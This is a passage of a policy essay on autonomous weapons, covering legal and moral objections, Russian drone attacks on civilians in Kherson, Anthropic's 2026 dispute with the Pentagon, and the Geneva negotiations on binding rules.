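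Heller also disagrees with Sparrow that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. The law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and Heller argues that there are only a few accepted ways to do so, such as laying down weapons and raising both hands. A soldier who privately wants to give up but shows no sign of it is still a lawful target. Heller also doubts that people detect fake surrenders any better than machines do. He argues that if soldiers could reliably spot the trick, their enemies would have stopped trying it long ago.

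Heller is right that the law relies on outward signs, which makes the task easier than Sparrow suggests. But this doesn't help soldiers too badly wounded to signal, and recognising raised hands protects nobody unless the designers make the weapon hold its fire in response.

More broadly, Heller thinks critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. He cites decades of psychological research showing that real people often fail to do these things, especially in danger. He therefore expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers "ever have or ever will."

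This is a strong argument against assuming that a human will judge well, but it is weaker when the alternative to an autonomous drone is a piloted one. Many of the failings that Heller and Arkin describe come from fear, and a pilot several kilometres away is rarely in danger from the person on the screen. He can wait and look again, as Arkin hoped robots would. Pilots have nevertheless become prime targets in Ukraine, as Kramer reported for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026).

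### Pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson

Pilots can be cruel even when they are far from danger. Since July 2024, Russian pilots have used small drones to attack civilians in and around Kherson, a Ukrainian-held city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, describes how they chased people who were walking, cycling or driving, dropped explosives on them, and attacked ambulances. Many of the victims were older people who couldn't move fast enough to escape. One woman was walking her dog when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, but explosives landed on both sides of her, leaving her with concussion and shrapnel wounds.

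The pilots could see whom they were attacking. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the commission identified no soldiers or military equipment at the scene of the incidents it investigated. It interviewed 91 people and established where 124 of the published videos were filmed. It concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by 10 March 2025.

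A later report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) found the same pattern along more than 300 kilometres of the river and its estuary, in three regions. Local authorities reported over 200 dead and 2,000 injured there since July 2024. One woman said she couldn't hang her laundry outside because it would show that people lived there. The commission concluded that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive residents out.

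The commission could not enter Russian-held territory, and Russia did not answer its requests for access and information. It therefore could not determine whether Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians there, as Russia alleged. The evidence against the Russian pilots is still strong, because much of it comes from their own cameras. Telegram channels linked to their units published the footage.

The same channels published a map with about 45 square kilometres coloured red. One post warned that civilians who moved inside this "red zone" did so at their own risk, because "any movement is a target". The zone closely resembles the free-fire zones in Vietnam. The pilots could easily have told civilians from soldiers, but they attacked as if their target profile were anything that moved.

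Having a human choose each target therefore protects civilians only if that person wants to spare them or fears the consequences of killing them. But the findings don't show that software would have spared these people, since commanders who wanted them dead could have sent autonomous drones with a target profile of "person". Such drones might have killed more people, because the army would not have needed a pilot for each attack.

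### Respect for the person killed

Some critics would object to autonomous killing even if the weapon never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that the decision to use force against someone is so grave that a human should make it afresh each time. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer say that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point. On this view, even when an army may lawfully kill an enemy soldier, it owes it to him that another person recognises what killing him means.

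Heller replies that armies have long killed people without giving them this recognition. The crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet doesn't see the people below. Many American drone strikes targeted groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose names nobody knew. Heller also doubts that victims would prefer a human killer. He cites the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, who suggests that it might be worse to be killed by someone who could take pity on you and doesn't.

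These comparisons show that the objection applies to much more than autonomous weapons. They don't refute it, because someone could conclude that high-altitude bombing is disrespectful too. The cases also differ, because a drone has the soldier on camera and its users have arranged for nobody to watch. Better data can't settle whether this makes the killing worse, because that is a moral question. Heller himself accepts that people who start from this premise cannot be argued out of it.

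The Kherson attacks count against the view that human attention is enough for respect. The pilots watched their victims closely, and Telegram channels often set the videos of the attacks to music. In the commission's view, publishing the videos was itself a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. A defender of human judgement could still say that it makes respect possible without ensuring it.

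Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons violate the respect owed to enemies, but he accepts that one might see the robot as a tool of the officer who releases it. The relationship that matters would then be between that officer and the people he intends to kill. If so, an officer who thought hard before launch about who might be in the area would show them some respect. But the officer still wouldn't know which of them the weapon would kill, or what that person would be doing at the time.

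### Who answers for the deaths

Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who works at a law institute in The Hague, argues that autonomous weapons leave a gap in criminal law. A conviction requires intent tied to a specific attack. He thinks this intent is missing when operators choose only a category of target and a jammed drone selects the victim. He expects that a commander would probably never face trial if the drone unforeseeably killed someone while nobody was watching.

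He contrasts this with a view he attributes to the legal scholar Schmitt, that the people who deploy the weapon remain responsible for what it does, including for any precautions they leave to it. Heller, who holds that people, not weapons, decide to kill, agrees that there is no special gap in responsibility.

Heller adds that armies have long attacked without a specific victim in mind. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers also fire into areas where they only suspect the enemy is hiding. These precedents show that an attack can be lawful when the attacker has only a general intention. But a submarine is military by nature, so the torpedo's users don't have to worry about it finding a similar-looking civilian one. Firing into a suspected position is closer to an area attack, and depends on sound judgement about who is there.

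Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. A prosecutor could first ask whether the attack on the petrol station was itself a crime. Intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies. According to Kramer, local air-defence officials said Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as military recruitment centres. If the station had no military use and the planners knew it, they had the intent this crime requires.

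It would be harder to convict them of killing the three people. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, treats a result as intended if the person knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Anyone who sends a bomb to propane tanks at a petrol station on a Monday morning should expect deaths, but a court might want more certainty than that. The drone also never reached the tanks, and killed people only because it hit a wall.

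The same difficulties would arise if a cruise missile hit a building on its way to fixed coordinates. Autonomy therefore makes little difference to the guilt of the people who chose this station, and Schmitt's view fits the case better.

A bigger obstacle may be identifying the people responsible. In Kherson, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine identified several drone units, operators and commanders, and the published videos showed what the pilots had seen. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia have no such video, but they have the drone's software. If Ukrainian experts have interpreted its code correctly, it is a written record of what the developers wanted the drone to hit, a kind of record a pilot wouldn't leave.

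The code could also help link the attack to the developers. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the developers had used virtual reality to train the drone to track specific objects. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants the companies that build such systems to be liable as well. That makes sense when a company selects the training images and helps write the target profile.

His argument is stronger in a different kind of case. Suppose a commander sends a selective drone to attack soldiers in a village. He believes the manufacturer's claim that it kills 1% of the civilians it encounters, but the true rate is 5%, and the drone kills a farmer. The commander chose lawful targets and did not want or expect this death. On Schmitt's view, the commander must answer for his precautions, such as whether he asked how the manufacturer had tested the drone. His army could discipline him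 for carelessness. His government could owe compensation if the attack broke the law, because states are responsible for what their forces do. But an international court would be unlikely to convict him of a war crime for carelessness alone.

Criminal law therefore does have a gap, but it predates autonomous weapons. The American crews who bombed Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan didn't mean to attack the Red Cross either. Autonomous weapons could widen the gap, because more deaths would happen without anyone having seen the victim.

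A commander who sends an area-attack drone into an inhabited village knows that it will kill the residents. If he instead sends a selective drone that kills one resident in 20, he can truthfully say that he expected each of them to survive, but in a village of 20 people he should still expect one death.

### Jamming and fast attacks

A person can judge a strike only if he can see the target in time. Jamming often makes this impossible for a pilot who relies on radio, so an army that insisted on human approval would have to give up some attacks or use artillery instead.

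Radio jamming doesn't always rule out human control. Some pilots control their drones through a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't block, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Pilots can also leave only the last stretch to the software. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, which is long enough for a soldier to drop his rifle and raise his hands. But the pilot's information is still much more recent than that of planners whose last surveillance flight ended hours earlier.

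Speed is a better reason to let a weapon strike without a human approving each target. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. A ship's crew can decide when to switch on a defensive gun such as Phalanx, but it doesn't have time to study each incoming missile and discuss what to do.

This argument works because a missile has no one on board and can't surrender. It doesn't justify letting a drone hunt infantry, who rarely have to be killed within seven seconds. Even in air defence, the Patriot shootdowns show that a crew needs to judge carefully when to allow automatic fire, because friendly pilots may be flying nearby.

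According to Kramer, some experts go further and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because such weapons can make decisions before they strike, whereas an ordinary shell falls on whatever is below. This is a good argument for software that can call off a strike, but that software doesn't have to replace the pilot. A drone could attack only when a person has chosen the target and the software has found no sign of a child or a surrender.

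### Not reliable enough yet

One can also accept autonomous weapons in principle but consider today's too unreliable. The AI company Anthropic took this position in February 2026, in a dispute with the US defence department. The department wanted permission to use the company's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

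In its statement, Anthropic called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. It said that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems, the most advanced models, were not yet reliable enough to power them. It also said that it had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

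Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a different reason for each exception. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that using current models in autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians, while mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. More reliable models, with proper oversight, would resolve his objection to autonomous weapons but not his objection to mass surveillance.

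Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary, responded by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the American military personally. Apart from the insults, his complaint is about who should set the limits on what the army does within the law. There is a reasonable case that this should be an elected government rather than a supplier, but that has no bearing on whether the models are reliable enough. Amodei refused to give way, and Anthropic said the department's new contract language made "virtually no progress" on the two exceptions, according to another Fortune (2026) article.

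The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A judge in northern California found this to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). One judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*), and Anthropic was considering its options. The two cases were separate, because the Washington court doesn't hear appeals from California. Both concerned the label, so neither could settle whether AI is reliable enough to select targets.

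The dispute also has limited relevance to small drones. Anthropic makes large general-purpose models, while the drone in Zaporizhzhia ran its software on a small, cheap computer. Armies can build such drones without help from a leading AI company.

Anyone who takes the middle position has to decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be. Amodei wrote that, without proper oversight, AI could not be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. Heller would probably say that this compares the machine with an idealised soldier. If the standard is how real soldiers behave, autonomous weapons could meet it much sooner, at least against easy targets in places where the army has tested them.

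This position also does little to prevent wider use. People who hold it have no objection left once a weapon passes the test, which is when commanders have the best reason to send it to busier places.

### What better selection would not answer

Better selection would answer some of these objections and leave others untouched:

| Objection | Would better selection answer it? |
|---|---|
| The weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers | Yes, if it makes fewer errors in the places where the army uses it |
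| It attacks soldiers who are surrendering or wounded | Partly, because some of them give no visible sign |
| People send it to attack civilians | No, it would find them more reliably |
| Nobody intended the death, so nobody is guilty | No, and rarer errors are harder to foresee |
| Nobody considers the person before killing him | No |
| Leaders will use force more readily | No, it makes this more likely |

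Heller rejects most objections to autonomous weapons. The one he finds most persuasive is that they would make governments readier to go to war by lowering the risk to their own soldiers. He thinks critics even understate this objection, because a lower risk to civilians would have the same effect. He replies that most weapons developed over the past century have also made war easier to start, but that doesn't make the problem any smaller.

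Requiring a human at the strike wouldn't remove this problem either, because a careful pilot also filters targets. In the village example, the pilot cut the number of civilians attacked from nine to three. If a commander who accepts at most 0.1 expected civilian deaths could use the drone alone with up to 2 civilians nearby, the same commander could use it with this pilot where there are up to 6.

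## Rules on targets, areas and human control

A commander can keep every attack within the law and still cause more civilian deaths overall by attacking more often and in places with more civilians. Existing law judges each attack separately, so prohibiting this increase would require a new rule.

In Geneva, states have discussed rules on what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, how predictable its effects must be, and what people must do to control it. The GGE on LAWS included all of these in its December 2025 draft. It had already concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

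The December draft would have flatly prohibited weapons that nobody can use without breaking the laws of war, but using those is already illegal. Its limits on targets, area and time were only measures that states "should" take.

### Limits on the target

Every weapon that finds its own targets needs a target profile, and Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposed basing rules on these profiles. Such rules can apply regardless of how accurate the software is.

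Under the December draft, states should restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects", a vague term that might include a civilian bus while it carries soldiers. The group's July draft contained no such restriction. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed limiting these weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It presented this as the return of a provision from earlier drafts, although the December wording was looser.

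The ICRC also proposed a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Under this ban, a drone could still attack a crewed tank, because the tank is the target.

One reason for the ban is the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also fears that if armies develop such weapons, police and other security forces may use them too. Police work falls under human rights law, which allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A drone that compares people with a profile can't judge whether a man with a knife would put it down if somebody talked to him.

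The ICRC also worries that armed groups and criminals will acquire or modify these weapons. A treaty would do less to prevent this, because the parts are cheap and easy to buy, but it could discourage armies from developing and selling the software.

Of all the proposals, the ban on targeting people best guards against wider use. The rule doesn't depend on accuracy, so a commander who gets a more accurate filter has no stronger case for an exception. But the ban could lead to more civilian deaths. An army that obeyed it while jamming grounded its piloted drones might go back to shelling, which in the earlier example would have killed 40 civilians in places where selective drones killed 4.

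Restricting drones to military objectives by nature still allows the number of mistakes to grow with the number of civilian objects in the area. Suppose a drone that hunts tanks mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank. It would make 0.001 mistakes on average over a stretch of front line with ten civilian vehicles, and 0.5 over a city with 5,000. The rule would not keep the drone out of the city if the enemy had parked a tank there.

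Either rule would be hard to check because a drone can use the same camera and computer to target tanks or people. The ICRC's ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target people, so an army that reprogrammed an anti-tank drone to attack people would violate the ban. But outsiders might learn of the change only if they recovered a wreck with readable code, as Ukrainian experts did in Zaporizhzhia.

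### Limits on area, time and number

The December draft listed limits on the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Under the draft, states should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and make sure that they can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a jammed drone that nobody can deactivate would meet the last requirement if it had a timer that disabled it.

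These limits matter most in an area attack, but a tight border also puts fewer people at risk when a commander trusts a selective drone too much.

However, a small area can be crowded. Suppose a rule allows each drone to search one square kilometre, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of civilians. In farmland with two people outdoors per square kilometre, it would flag 0.1 civilians on average. In a town with 2,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, it would flag 100. If the drone may strike only once, it can act on only one of those mistakes, so in the town a limit on engagements protects people far better than the limit on area. But the limit on engagements is weak if the army can send a hundred drones, each allowed one strike. The draft did refer to the "scale of the operation", so a government could count all hundred together.

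A time limit has a similar weakness unless it runs from the last reliable check of the area, because a ten-minute search can begin hours after that check.

The draft also tied these limits to whether users can "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects. As filters improve, a commander could argue that he can anticipate the effects of a larger or longer search, so the limits would loosen just when wider use becomes most tempting. A fixed maximum would avoid this problem but would be needlessly strict in an empty desert. A ban on searching inhabited places would address the danger more directly, but the December draft had none.

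### Predictable effects and reliable machines

The December draft prohibited using autonomous weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also called for legal reviews, tests that include realistic simulations, and measures against automation bias. The July draft required that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, traceable means people can reconstruct what the weapon did, and explainable means they can understand why. The ICRC considered these requirements essential to meaningful human control.

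Better testing protects civilians from weapons that are worse than their makers claim. But a good result also allows commanders to use the weapon near more people. In the earlier example, a successful trial let a commander with a limit of 0.1 expected deaths per attack move from attacking in places with 0.7 civilians to attacking in places with 10.

Suppose the drone's true error rate was 0.5% all along. On average, a hundred attacks near 0.7 civilians each would kill about 0.35 civilians, and a hundred near 10 civilians each would kill 5. Expected deaths have risen about fourteenfold, even though the trial didn't change the drone and the commander is still well within his limit.

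This isn't a good reason to skip the trial. Without one, a less careful commander might believe the manufacturer and send a bad drone to the same places as a good one. A reliability standard would be more effective if approval covered only the conditions in which testers had tried the weapon, so that a drone tested at the front would need a separate trial before an army could send it to a town. Even then, the standard would limit the risk to each civilian but not the number of attacks.

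### The human role

The key requirement in the December draft was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". People had to assess the legal obligations, and a responsible chain of command had to operate the weapon. Without human intervention, the weapon was not allowed to change its own mission significantly, for example through machine learning during the flight.

None of this required a person to approve each strike. Italy described control in the final report as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting. So a commander who chose the area, profile and time limit before launch could argue that he had exercised control, even if nobody could watch the attack.

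If a pilot had to approve each strike, a commander might send drones closer to civilians, because a careful pilot makes fewer mistakes than the software alone. But pilots are scarce. An army with 20 pilots who can each handle ten attacks a day can make 200 attacks a day, however many drones it buys. Without the requirement, an army with 2,000 drones could make 2,000 attacks a day. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to limiting the number of attacks.

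It helps to apply the rules to the two attacks of 2024 and 2026, assuming that the reports about them are accurate:

| Rule | Test near Bakhmut | Strike on Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Forbidden | Allowed, because the target was propane tanks |
| Only military objectives by nature | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Limited area and time | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
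| A person approves each strike | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the petrol station had no military use, the strike on Zaporizhzhia was already illegal. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would still help, because Russia could no longer defend such a strike by claiming that the Ukrainian army bought fuel there. Ukrainian army lorries may well refuel at ordinary petrol stations, but under this rule that would not make the stations lawful targets.

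### From the December draft to the final report

The restriction to military objects was gone from the text by July 2026, and more was cut in the last days of the September session. On 3 September the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Armenia wanted the text to address the danger that exported weapons end up in the wrong hands.

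The group adopted its final report by consensus the next night. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covered only the laws of war, whereas earlier versions had covered all international law, so it left out the human rights rules that matter most for policing. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

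France listed other missing provisions, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. Panama said some of the practical guidance on human control was missing too. The report did keep a requirement for human control and judgement, as well as restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law.

The earlier loss of the restriction on targets probably matters more for wider use than the loss of the reliability requirements. Armies have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, but little reason to give up a whole class of targets unless their enemies do too.

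The definition fared better. Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood it, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. In the group's view, a weapon is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. The exclusion for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it picks among them, it is still an autonomous weapon. This weakens the argument Russia could make about Zaporizhzhia, because "propane tanks" is a class, and there is no sign that anyone had identified the individual tanks.

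### Why some states object

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said international law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. In November, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called restrictive measures "premature", according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

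The United States objected in more technical terms. At the 3 September session, its delegate wanted the text to state existing law accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not law. At the preparatory meeting, the United States asked for several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each country does.

Turkey, which produces the Kargu-2 drone, went furthest in limiting what it had agreed to. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it stated that every "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has. It added that human control does not mean "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

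India wanted to protect research and warned against stigmatising new technology. But stigma was a large part of how the mine ban worked, so a rule that avoided stigma would lose one of the few restraints on states that have not joined a treaty.

The American request for legal accuracy is reasonable, because a text that mixes existing duties with new ones could let a government claim that the old duties are optional too. But if states then remove whatever goes beyond existing law, the remaining text can do little about wider use, which can result from attacks that are each lawful. The ICRC states that its two proposals are additions to existing law.

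One of the less important disputes was over the word "lethal" in the definition. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. The word changed little, because the December draft also covered weapons that only injure people or damage objects.

### American and Ukrainian policy

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, in its edition of 25 January 2023 (cited in Sari 2026). It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive doesn't forbid weapons that target people. A weapon must complete its attack within the area and time its commander intends, but the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander who trusts a weapon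 more can choose a larger area.

In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva group, the United States said its definitions focus on the fact that people "can rely on the weapon systems to select and engage targets". It added that people remain responsible for their decisions when they use such weapons. The wider-use argument is about the same reliance. People's responsibility for each decision does little to limit how many decisions they make.

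The political climate in Washington has since become less favourable to limits. In September 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation objected that the resolution could lead towards global governance of the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons, but the United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

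Ukraine's reported ban on using AI in the final stage of attacks on enemy personnel is stricter on this point than the American directive, and resembles the ICRC's proposal. It still lets software pick out vehicles and equipment. But a national rule is easy to change, and Ukraine was already discussing looser ones in 2026. A treaty would be somewhat harder to abandon, though frightened governments have recently left the mine ban treaty.

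### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. A group of 50 states led by Ireland wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

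The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank as supporters tried to win over Russia and the United States. On Friday afternoon it still called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

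Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. But The Guardian gives almost the same final wording as Løvold, and reports that the instrument may carry no legal obligations. States are to finish it by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Before the last night of talks, EconoTimes reported that a draft of the conference's report included costs for the expert group in 2027 and put autonomous weapons on the agenda of a meeting in 2028.

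The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems, because states could still turn the instrument into a protocol if they all agreed. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because an instrument without them could consist mainly of testing, training and legal reviews, which make commanders more confident in a weapon without limiting where they send it.

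Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them in another forum, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s. South Africa, South Korea and India had warned in September against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty would probably not include the United States or Russia, whose drones reportedly killed civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It could still help limit wider use, because armies that try to spare civilians are the most likely to use the drones closer to civilians if the filter improves, and their governments are more likely to sign.
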